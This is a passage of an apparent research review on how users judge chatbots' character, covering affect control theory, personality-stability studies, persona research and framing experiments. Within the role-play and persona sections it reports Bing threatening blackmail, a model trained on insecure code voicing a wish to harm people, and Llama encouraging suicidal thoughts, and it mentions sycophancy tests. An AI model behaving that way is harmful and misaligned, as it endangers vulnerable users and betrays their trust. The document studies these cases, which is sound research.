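The researchers who recorded her concluded that conversation can entrench stereotypes even in someone who rejects them afterwards. Three role plays by one person, always in the same order, can't show that. Clinicians often agree with patients to put them at ease, and she may have been doing the same. The researchers also asked the model why it had portrayed the patients as it did and treated its answers as insight into its reasoning, which Erdal's examples give good reason not to do.

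### What a few transcripts can establish

Close reading is good for showing that something happens and in what order. A single human caller whom listeners mistook for a machine is enough to prove that people can have the impression of a machine without one being there. A rating taken at the end of the fake-links conversation would have recorded that the user thought the model dishonest, but not that he raised the idea first and the model then agreed.

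Erdal found most of the 24 conversations by searching for two consecutive replies in which the model apologised, so they can't show how often models apologise or users complain. Transcripts are also a poor guide to what people privately believe. The man who wrote "Dick move dude" may have been angry or amused. Conversation analysts fairly reply that they study the understanding that people display to each other, but an impression, as this report uses the word, is a judgement that someone still holds after the conversation.

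A transcript can't show what the user would have thought if the model had answered differently, but an experiment could. The model would give every participant the same dead link and, when they complained, respond with an excuse, an apology or a confession, chosen at random. Participants would then rate its honesty and competence. If the ratings were the same for all three responses, the turn-by-turn view would be much less interesting.

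To test this view, participants would have to hold the conversation themselves. At the end of one LYRIC printout, Garfinkel distinguished a "docile text", which someone can inspect afterwards, from the same exchange as it first happens, when nobody knows what comes next. Many experiments on chatbots use docile texts. Byeon and colleagues, for example, showed people screenshots of finished answers. Those readers could judge a chatbot's manner, but they couldn't challenge an answer and see how the chatbot replied.

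## Affect control theory: predicting impressions from labels and acts

Affect control theory, which the American sociologist David Heise developed in the 1970s, uses a label such as "chatbot" and an act such as "helps" to calculate how good, strong and lively the chatbot will seem after the act. Conversation analysts can describe how a user's view of a chatbot changed, but they don't try to predict the change in numbers. Like typification, affect control theory assumes that a label brings expectations with it. Researchers measure those expectations with surveys, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can observe a type.

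### Three numbers for every word

Survey participants rate a word for evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or powerless) and activity (lively or quiet). The scales run from about −4 to 4, where 1 means "slightly", 2 "quite" and 3 "extremely". Researchers average the answers of a few dozen people to get the word's standing rating in their culture. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) lists "professor" at 1.7 for evaluation, 1.8 for potency and 0.5 for activity, and "student" at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. English speakers evidently think the two are about equally good, but that professors are more powerful and students livelier.

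Events produce passing impressions that differ from these ratings. A professor who yells at a student seems much less nice than professors in general, and more active. To measure such changes, researchers ask people to rate an actor, an act and the act's object, first separately and then in a sentence that combines them. In the largest study of this kind, which Heise describes in *Empirically Investigating Determinants of Normative Processes*, students in North Carolina rated these elements using 515 sentences. The study yielded nine equations, one for each of the three ratings of the actor, act and object, which explain between 61% and 84% of the variance. Some terms in the equations multiply two ratings. For example, when someone is cruel to an evil person, the product of the two negative evaluations is positive, so the actor seems less bad.

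The theory calls the gap between standing ratings and passing impressions deflection:

*D* = Σ (*f* − *τ*)²

Here *f* is a standing rating, *τ* is the matching impression after the event, and the sum covers all nine ratings. More unexpected events have higher deflection. According to the theory, professors advise students more often than they yell at them because people act to keep deflection low. Jung and Hoey (2017) add in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* that observers may give a new label to someone who acts out of character. The salesman did something similar when he decided that his jovial visitor was really a moralist.

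### A chatbot helps and then disappoints

Shank, Hammond and Sajjad (2025), in *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction*, give the ratings needed for an example. "A chatbot" scores 0.09, −0.07 and 0.74, which is close to neutral but slightly lively. "Helps" scores 3.43, 2.56 and 1.62, "disappoints" −2.42, −0.30 and −0.33, and "a person" 0.92, 0.59 and 0.43. Kriegel (2013) gives the 1978 American equations in a master's thesis that compares them with equations for Arabic speakers.

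The equation for how good the actor seems has a constant and 24 terms, of which these matter most here:

*A*′ = −0.25 + 0.44*A* + 0.41*B* + 0.13*BO* + smaller terms

*A*, *B* and *O* are the evaluations of the actor, act and object. For a chatbot that helps a person, the sum is −0.25 + 0.04 + 1.41 + 0.41 − 0.37 = 1.24. Nearly all of the rise comes from the act, since the label is almost neutral. For the second event, the impressions from the first event replace the standing ratings of the chatbot and the person.

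| | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, standing rating | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| After it helps a person | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| After it then disappoints the person | −1.09 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

If the deposit advice counts as helping and the wrong sum as disappointing, the tenant should now see the chatbot as slightly bad, but also as a little stronger than it seemed at the start. The second decimal place in these predictions means little, because the ratings are decades newer than the equations.

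In the equations, the latest act counts most. A chatbot that helps and then disappoints ends at −1.09, while one that disappoints and then helps ends at 0.22. Asch's listeners instead let the first traits they heard affect how they interpreted the later ones, though they were hearing about a person's traits and not a series of acts. The equations also give an earlier disappointment more weight than earlier help. The disappointment lowers a helpful chatbot's score by 1.02 points, whereas the help raises a disappointing chatbot's score by only 0.29, from −1.38 to −1.09. That fits the claim by Fiske and colleagues that a reputation for meaning well is easy to lose.

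The deflections are less convincing. They are about 6.3 for helping and 5.6 for disappointing, so the theory predicts that a chatbot that lets someone down is no more surprising than one that helps. This follows from the neutral rating of "chatbot", but it would seem odd to anyone who relies on one every day.

The equations can also be used to suggest a new label for the chatbot. After both acts, its three numbers are very close to the standing rating of "a Twitter bot" (−1.18, 0.26 and 0.70). This is only a rough guide, because in the theory the new label is the one that the event would best confirm, which may not be the nearest.

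### How accurate are the predictions?

Shank, Hammond and Sajjad tested the equations on 55 technologies, including smartphones, spam bots and Netflix's recommendation algorithm. They paired each with a human identity that had similar ratings, such as "a womanizer" for the spam bot. 405 American adults read sentences in which one of these helped, failed, pleased or disappointed a person, and then rated the actor. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it came within one point of the average rating.

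In a second study, 241 people read about interactions between people and eight conversational technologies, among them Siri, Amazon Alexa and "a chatbot". Either the person or the technology could be the one acting, and the acts included misunderstanding, deceiving, obeying and listening to the other.

| Share of predictions within one point | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 technologies | 66.4% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
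| Matched human identities | 86.4% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Conversational technologies, as actors | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Conversational technologies, as objects | 64.2% | 95.0% | 56.7% |

The equations predicted impressions of humans clearly better than impressions of technologies on evaluation and activity, but the difference on potency could be due to chance. Their performance on technologies is still respectable, given that they were fitted to sentences about people. One likely source of error is that computers in Shank's earlier experiments usually left less extreme impressions than humans who did the same thing, so equations based on humans would predict impressions of computers that are too extreme.

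Shank and colleagues chose the one-point cutoff because one point separates "slightly" from "quite", but they call it arbitrary. With a cutoff of half a point, accuracy in the first study drops to about 35% for technologies and 45% for humans. With two points, it rises above 90% for technologies and 95% for humans. Accuracy is higher for humans at each cutoff, so the comparison is sound, but the conclusion that the theory is right "two-thirds to three-fourths of the time" depends on the cutoff.

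A better test would compare the equations' predictions with a simple forecast, such as that the event changes nothing. The researchers suspect that being spoken to barely affects how powerful a technology seems. If so, a forecast of no change would have done about as well as the equations did in reaching the 95.0% in the table. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the equations and how much from the standing ratings that go into them.

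The study did not include ChatGPT. Shank and colleagues suggest that the theory may work better for newer systems because they seem more humanlike. This is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess, given that the theory worked better for humans.

The participants also never talked to the technology. They read single sentences in which it disappointed or deceived someone. The tenant has to decide for herself whether "1,185" was a failure, a disappointment or a deception, and her choice determines which numbers go into the equation. Garfinkel's account covers how people make this choice when they interpret an unclear reply, so the two approaches could complement each other.

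### Software program, bot or artificial intelligence

A company can call the same product a chat program, a chatbot or a chat AI. In *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020) analyzed 59 Americans' ratings of 25 general labels for technology. "A software program" scored 1.46 for evaluation, 0.76 for potency and 0.18 for activity. "An artificial intelligence" seemed slightly less good but stronger, at 1.13, 1.41 and 0.48. "A bot" scored −0.38, 1.10 and 0.08, and was the only label rated more bad than good, though its evaluation ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

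Familiar labels tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.52. Labels for autonomous or intelligent technology averaged 0.96 for evaluation, compared with 1.60 for traditional technology. People may like what they know, but "bot" was more familiar than most of the advanced labels and still got the lowest rating, perhaps because people associate the word with spam bots.

Combined with the 1978 equations, these ratings predict how much a label should matter. At baseline, "software program" is rated 1.84 points higher than "bot". After the system helps a person, the predicted evaluations are 2.19 and 0.98, a gap of 1.2. After it disappoints a person, they are −1.02 and −1.51, a gap of 0.5. A flattering label should therefore raise evaluations more after a good answer than after a bad one, which experiments could test by relabeling the same output. Disappointing a person also lowers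 the predicted evaluation of the software program by 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the bot, so users of the "software program" should feel more pressure to rethink what they are dealing with.

### What three numbers leave out

Some researchers want to build the theory into machines. In *EmoACT* (Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot uses the user's expression, gaze and distance to estimate what the user thinks of it. It compares this estimate with its own identity and displays the emotion that the theory prescribes. Campos-Castillo proposes a chatbot filter that would calculate the deflection of each possible reply and reject those above a threshold.

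Campos-Castillo also argues that "girlfriend" and "AI" are dissonant identities, so a companion chatbot that suddenly reminds a user it is an AI may cause distress. A gentler way would be for the chatbot to move from girlfriend to friend, then to personal assistant and finally to AI. The dissonance is plausible, but the published ratings give it little support. In the 2020 survey, the human identity closest to "a computer system" was "boyfriend", only 0.05 points away. "An artificial intelligence" is less than one point from "boyfriend" on every scale. If people find the combination jarring, the reason must be what the words mean, which the equations don't include.

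The same problem affects judgements of character. Evaluation combines moral goodness, warmth and pleasantness, so a kind liar and a blunt truth-teller could get the same score. A single scale also cannot capture the split that Asch found between judgements of generosity and honesty. Competence has no scale of its own. Potency comes closest, but a computer virus is potent (1.88) without being competent in a way that would help the tenant. The theory can predict whether she will think well or badly of the chatbot, but not whether she will think it dishonest or just bad at arithmetic.

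### Are the ratings settled?

The theory depends on standing ratings that people share and that change slowly. Hoey and colleagues report that averages from a few dozen people are extremely stable over long periods. Technologies may be different. Shank (2010), in *An Affect Control Theory of Technology*, argued that the theory applies to machines if people treat interactions with them as social, give them shared labels and agree on how to rate those labels. He relied on the work of Nass and his colleagues for the first condition, so doubts about their account also affect his.

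To check the third, he used ratings of 80 technology-related terms by 174 students in Georgia. The students agreed on evaluation about as much as people do when rating human identities, but less on potency and activity. Regular users of a technology usually rated it higher than other students did. For example, students who visited Wikipedia rated it 2.72 on evaluation, while other students rated it 1.16. Using a technology may lead people to like it, or they may have liked it before they started. Either way, a single cultural average describes neither group well.

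The students also rated old devices much lower than their replacements. Women rated the VCR 0.24 on evaluation and the DVD player 3.23. Shank saw a pattern of ratings falling as technologies become obsolete, though he compared different devices at one time and did not track any of them over the years.

His later list, published in 2025, allows a rough check against the 2008 ratings. Most of its raters were women, so the fairest comparison is with the women of 2008. GPS scored 3.06 with those women and 2.99 in the later list. "Robot" fell from 1.38 to 0.69, although with about 40 raters each time, some of that drop could be chance. It seems ratings can stay stable when a technology keeps doing the same job. What chatbots do has changed, and the 2025 rating of "a chatbot" comes from only 38 people, after 28% of those asked skipped it.

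The equations also vary between populations. In the American equation, the actor's existing evaluation has a slightly larger coefficient (0.44) than the act's (0.41). In Kriegel's simplified equation for Arabic speakers, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.38, so a chatbot's label should matter less to them than its behaviour. His sample was only 31 people, mostly men and all immigrants to the United States.

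BayesAct, Hoey and colleagues' version of the theory, handles unsettled ratings by replacing the single standing rating with a probability distribution, which each event updates. The tenant could start out unsure whether she was dealing with an assistant or a bot, and become surer with each reply. This is more realistic for a new technology, and it brings the theory close to the view that people learn a chatbot's character from samples of its behaviour. But a researcher who can choose the tenant's initial uncertainty can fit many more outcomes, so the prediction is a real test only if the researcher makes that choice before seeing the outcome.

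## The view that there is no stable character to perceive

Every account so far could be true even if chatbots had no character. Garfinkel's students believed they were getting answers from a thoughtful adviser when the answers came from a table of random numbers, and sceptics suspect that users of modern chatbots make a similar mistake. They accept that the tenant has an impression of a careful or careless adviser, but doubt that the chatbot has any settled tendency to be either, so her impression may have nothing to match.

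### A role with no actor behind it

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) start from the fact that developers first train a language model to continue text from the internet, which includes novels, screenplays and interviews with every sort of character. If the text so far is the start of a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful assistant's reply. Each turn adds to the description of the character, so a user can lead the model to play a different part, deliberately or not. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on a version of GPT-4, threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock figures in fiction.

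According to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model, unlike a human actor, has no character of its own apart from its roles, and it is "role-play all the way down". On this view, someone who provokes a chatbot into abuse has brought out another of its roles rather than its real nature.

They think even the word "role" suggests too much commitment, and use the game of 20 questions to explain why. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot may pick nothing, give answers that fit its earlier ones, and settle on an object only when the guesser gives up. If the guesser then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the answers. On this account, characters work the same way. Many fit the conversation so far, each with some probability, and every reply rules some out.

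If the tenant complains about the wrong total and regenerates the reply several times, she may get an apology, then an excuse, then another apology. The role-play account explains this well, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot has no dispositions. If it apologises in 95 of 100 regenerated replies, it has a tendency to apologise, whether or not there is anybody behind the role. The argument works against a hidden person with beliefs and intentions, but to rule out dispositions as well, sceptics need evidence that the frequencies are unstable. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about models before developers train them further to act as assistants.

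### Six marks of a personality

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) make a more recent, evidence-based case in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They review whether language models' answers to personality questionnaires have six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait.

| A personality trait should | What the review found for language models |
|---|---|
| Come from inside the individual | Some coherent patterns, but answers vary with the test's format |
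| Be stable over time | Few studies, with conflicting results |
| Be consistent across situations | Scores change with prompts and conversation partners |
| Distinguish individuals | Most models give similar, socially desirable answers |
| Influence behaviour | Mixed results |
| Describe behaviour usefully | Items such as "I am the life of the party" make no sense |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models fully meet none of the six. That conclusion partly reflects missing evidence, since conflicting results on stability over time don't show that models are unstable. The fourth row is even somewhat reassuring for users, because if most models come out as agreeable, conscientious and calm, someone who expects the next chatbot to be agreeable and calm will usually be right. Zierahn and colleagues also allow that models may have stable characteristics, such as how strictly they follow instructions.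 They mainly argue against using human personality tests to find them.

Better questions may not solve the problem. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), in which two questionnaires adapted for language models had suitable items, but the answers still did not group into the Big Five traits. Dregger and colleagues found a related problem with people's impressions. In three experiments with 395 participants, ratings of chatbots partly fitted agreeableness and conscientiousness, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. Readers in the study by Byeon and colleagues could tell an extraverted chatbot from an introverted one, but they might not have sorted chatbots that way unprompted.

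### How far the scores move

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and reworded each question in 100 ways. In most of the experiments, they switched off the randomness in the models' word choice so that only these changes could affect the answers.

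Larger models answered more consistently, but even in models above 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Having models reason before answering generally made them less consistent, because they reached different conclusions by different arguments. Seeing their earlier answers made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent but the 19 smaller ones much less so. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not help.

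Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but a standard deviation of 0.3 is weak evidence for that. A model that answered 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% would have a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, since √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 250 times might vary as much, but the study includes no such comparison. It also measured only answers about behaviour rather than behaviour itself.

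*PTCBENCH* (2026) found more stability. In neutral conditions, five repeated trials gave almost the same personality scores for each system. Placing the systems in different locations shifted their scores, but the shifts were limited for the plain models and larger for AutoGen, a framework for building teams of AI agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, compared with 4 to 6 points for a similar framework called CAMEL, so the software around a model can evidently affect scores as much as the model does.

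### Taking after the user

If conversation shapes the role, different users should meet different characters. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) tested this with simulated users. GPT-4o mini played a user with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", in one of 50 scenarios, such as asking for a refund. One of seven models played the chatbot, with a helper's role but no assigned personality. The simulated user and the chatbot each took a 50-item personality test, exchanged ten messages each, and took the test again with the whole conversation in view. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each chatbot model.

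The chatbots' scores moved towards those of their users. The correlation between a user's score and the chatbot's shift on the same trait averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion. Chatbots also became less agreeable with emotionally stable users (correlation −0.30). The shifts were stronger in larger models, and the chatbots had no comparable effect on the users.

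A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the shifts, and real users are rarely as extreme as these. The chatbot also took its second test right after reading twenty messages to or from a cynic, which may have affected its answers more than it would affect its later advice. Still, although larger models are steadier when researchers shuffle the questions, they move further towards their users. A sceptic can fairly say that tests on a model by itself overstate how uniform its character will be in use.

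Someone who believes that chatbots have dispositions can answer that mirroring the user's manner is one, but an ordinary user can't see it. If the tenant is polite and worried, she meets a polite and concerned chatbot, while her brusque neighbour may meet a brisker one. Each has fair evidence of how the chatbot treats them but poor evidence of how it treats anyone else.

### The case for a trained character

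The best-developed opposing view accepts most of the role-play account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree that a model learns to simulate many characters from text, an idea they credit to Shanahan and colleagues, among others. Developers then train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant, rewarding the replies they want. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they are describing their own company's product. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that the company trains Claude to respond warmly.

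The most striking evidence from Marks and colleagues is that training a model to show one trait can bring out others. A model trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for may also start expressing a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that training changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Someone who secretly plants flaws is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only being obliging. Asch's listeners reasoned similarly when the word "cold" changed their whole view of a person. If traits cluster in models as they do in people, users have some justification for inferring one trait from another. They still can't rely on such inferences, since GPT-4o was more generous than people but less cooperative.

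The Assistant's preferences can also affect the words a model writes for another character. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between asking about a dice problem and asking for help with poisoning a city's water, and had the model continue the user's words. It gave 88% probability to the result that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Over many versions of this test, the same model before assistant training usually gave the two results about equal probability, so the preference evidently came from that training.

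Some behaviour fits the theory badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then said the sum was correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one that answers no to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who has inconsistent stage directions and fails to make the character believable. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if humanlike behaviour counts as character and everything else as a fault in the portrayal. They say they are unsure how completely the Assistant explains a chatbot's behaviour. The distinction also makes little practical difference to the tenant, who still has to check the next sum whether her wrong total came from a careless character or a poor portrayal of a careful one.

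Researchers have also looked for traits inside the models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of neural network activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues report such patterns for "evil", flattering users and making things up. Strengthening a pattern produces the behaviour, and both prompts and training can strengthen or weaken the pattern. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), these patterns change the most early in the initial training on text, long before anyone trains the model as an assistant.

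Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a larger set of characters in three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then calculated

*v* = *m*(assistant) − *m*(roles)

where *m*(assistant) is the average activity when the model answers as itself, and *m*(roles) the average when it plays other characters. How far a reply's activity lies along *v* shows how close the model is to its usual character. In all three models, this direction closely matched the main difference among the roles, with reviewers and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other.

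The models' default characters also differed. Google's Gemma was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Alibaba's Qwen to pensive and educational, and Meta's Llama to patient and diplomatic. This is some evidence, though from only three models, against the claim that models have no individual character.

The same study also supports the sceptics. The models stayed near their usual character during coding and other practical tasks, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range reduced such behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. A tenant who asks about clauses and totals probably sees the usual character, but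 that may be a poor guide to how the chatbot will respond if she later confides that she can't cope with losing her home.

### Mischel's dispute

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict what people do from measures of their traits. The correlations seldom exceeded about 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour. In one study he cited, from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. Children who were dishonest in one test were only slightly more likely to be dishonest in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Mischel argued that behaviour depends on the situation much more than broad traits such as honesty suggest.

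Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of anyone and that averages do much better. If separate acts correlate at *r*, two averages of *k* acts each should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.23, averages of nine acts correlate at 0.73. David Funder and Daniel Ozer added that some of the most famous effects of situations were only about 0.4 when expressed as correlations. Mischel himself later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations. One child lashes out when other children tease him but not when adults scold him, and another does the reverse. The two may be equally aggressive on average, but someone who knows their patterns can predict their behavior better than someone who knows only the average.

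The tenant is like someone who has watched one child take one test. Epstein's argument implies that more conversations would help her, as long as the company doesn't replace the model in the meantime. Shoda and Mischel's idea may suit chatbots even better. A model that apologises whenever a user asks whether it is sure has a stable pattern, but neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes it. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that models' traits vary with wording and settings, and calls for a "distributed" theory of personality in place of scales that assume a fixed structure.

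Situations may matter more for chatbots than Mischel thought they did for people. A dishonest child who behaves for a strict teacher still has the same memories and habits afterwards, whereas a system prompt can tell a model to play a different character from the first word. However, researchers can put a chatbot through exactly the same situation a thousand times, which nobody could do with a child.

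### Self-report, perception and behaviour

A chatbot's description of itself, people's impressions of it and its behaviour could each be stable without matching the others. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the first two in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each with a prompt that made it extremely high or low in one Big Five trait. Each chatbot filled in personality questionnaires. Each of 500 people used a different chatbot for a task such as planning a trip or practising a job interview, then rated its personality.

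The chatbots' self-ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness, but only at 0.20 to 0.33 for the other four traits. Zou and colleagues consider this poor agreement, though it is fairly ordinary by human standards. The average for the chatbots is about 0.32, and in an analysis of many studies that they cite, people's self-ratings correlated with other people's ratings of them at 0.36 on average. But the chatbots should have done better than people, since their prompts made them so extreme. Chatbots instructed to be highly neurotic rated themselves above 4.7 out of 5 on average in every task, while users' average ratings of them ranged from 2.3 to 3.1.

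People's ratings of a chatbot's personality also correlated with how much they liked using it. In travel planning, the correlation between perceived conscientiousness and user experience was 0.76, whereas no self-rated trait had a correlation above 0.19 in any task. But the same people rated both the personality and the experience, so a general liking for the chatbot could have raised both ratings.

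A study in *Chatbots with personality?* (Mainz University, 2026) compared seven language models with 70 people. Each model described itself ten times in German, through questionnaires and open questions about its interests, hopes and reactions to stress. These self-descriptions were fairly stable, and described the models as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people described themselves. Ten human raters who read the texts also rated the models higher than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability. The raters' impressions broadly matched the models' self-descriptions, but they were based on reading those self-descriptions, and nobody checked whether a model that described itself as conscientious did careful work.

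In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had twelve models rate their own traits and then compared these ratings with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking with a card game, and another tested sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters was clearly above chance.

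This is weaker evidence against a stable character than it seems. To score individual models, Han and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model with slightly different prompts and settings. If a model's character were perfectly fixed, its runs would differ only by chance, and its self-ratings could not predict those differences. In their other experiment, which avoids this problem, telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. However, Zierahn and colleagues review some studies in which prompted personalities did change moral choices and risk-taking, so the effect of a prompt probably depends on the behaviour.

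Self-reports can also stay the same while a character fades. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models given a strong persona changed by only 0.2 points between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, while observers' ratings of the persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the persona's wording. Asking the chatbot is therefore not a reliable way for the tenant to find out whether it is still being careful.

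None of these studies compares people's impressions with what the chatbot does later, the comparison that matters most to a user. Researchers have studied self-reports more because questionnaires cost very little to run. Zou and colleagues spent about $37 on their chatbots' self-reports and $1,092 on the human ratings.

### What an accurate impression would predict

An impression is accurate if it helps someone predict what the chatbot will do in conversations they haven't seen. "It admits a mistake when I point one out" is a better impression than "it is honest", which is too vague to test, provided the person can also say how often the chatbot will back down from a correct answer.

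She also has to do better than someone who knows only what chatbots are generally like. If the chance of an event is *q* and she predicts it with probability *p*, the average squared error of her prediction is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose chatbots on average admit 70% of real mistakes, her chatbot admits 60%, and she expects 90% because it was kind about her deposit. Her error is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If she ignored her impression and guessed 70%, her error would be 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. Her impression makes her predictions worse, even though she is right that the chatbot usually admits mistakes.

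Funder's theory of accuracy in judging people, which Zou and colleagues recommend for chatbots, explains how an impression could meet this standard. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the observer must be present, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The tenant's conversation does not meet the first condition, because until she points out the wrong total, the chatbot has done nothing that bears on whether it admits mistakes, even if its kindness may suggest that it would.

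Finally, the tenant has to be clear about which conversations her impression covers. Researchers could have people talk to a chatbot once and then predict its behaviour in their own next conversation, in a stranger's, and under a different system prompt. If assistant training fixes the character, as Marks and colleagues believe, predictions should be about as accurate for the stranger's conversation as for their own. If each user draws out a different role, they should be less accurate for the stranger's, and the tenant could be right about her own chatbot but give her neighbour bad advice about his.

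## Whether a label or description changes the judgement of the same output

Suppose the tenant's neighbour reads the same reply about the deposit but believes that a housing adviser typed it. If he finds it kinder or more reliable than the tenant did, the words alone can't explain the difference. Framing means describing the same system or reply in different ways, for example as a tool or a companion. The accounts disagree about how much framing should affect people's judgements.

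If style and manner trigger social responses, framing should matter little, because the words set off the reaction whatever people know about their source.

If people generalise from samples of behaviour, a description gives them a starting estimate that later evidence should outweigh. For example, one label might make the tenant 80% sure that a chatbot is careful, while another leaves her at 50%. If a careful chatbot is twice as likely as a careless one to give a good answer, one good answer raises these figures to 89% and 67%. Five good answers raise them to 99% and 97%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 2.

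Typification predicts that a label will have a more lasting effect, because people use the type to interpret each new reply. They may take sympathy as concern when it comes from an adviser, but as a stock response when it comes from a program. The label should change only the judgements on which the two types differ, and it should also change how people behave towards the chatbot.

### Machines, tools and companions

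Chen and colleagues made three videos about language models, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video covered uses and tips, and the companion video presented models as social partners. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated language models from 1 to 7 on each of the 40 mental capacities.

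| Average rating | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities (no significant difference) | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

Researchers often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The confidence intervals imply a *d* of roughly 0.4 for all 40 capacities together. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. But people who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), so people who attribute more of a mind to a system don't necessarily trust it more.

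The companion video also showed the model as a robot, while the other videos showed it as a box, and this difference may account for some of the effect. These participants were judging language models in general, without seeing any output.

In August 2025, 604 new people watched the same videos and rated ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. This time people also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one contradictory reply, Theta answered that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was banned.

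People gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with 85% of its consistent replies and 62% of its contradictory ones. After the machine video, the gap was wider, at 87% and 57%. Learning that a model writes by predicting one word after another may give people more reason to take a contradiction seriously. But half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer, so rejecting them more often didn't necessarily make people more accurate.

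Using Theta may also have weakened the videos' effect. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. There was a similar difference among people who saw the tool video, but no clear difference across all groups or in ratings of emotional capacities. The learning account predicts lower ratings after use, though Theta contradicted itself too often to be a typical chatbot.

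### The same chatbot with different motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 310 people tried a chatbot for mental health support. According to Scientific American, some heard that it was an ordinary text completion program without motives, some that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and some that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. About half of each group talked to GPT-3 and the rest to a version of ELIZA. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

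| Statement | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
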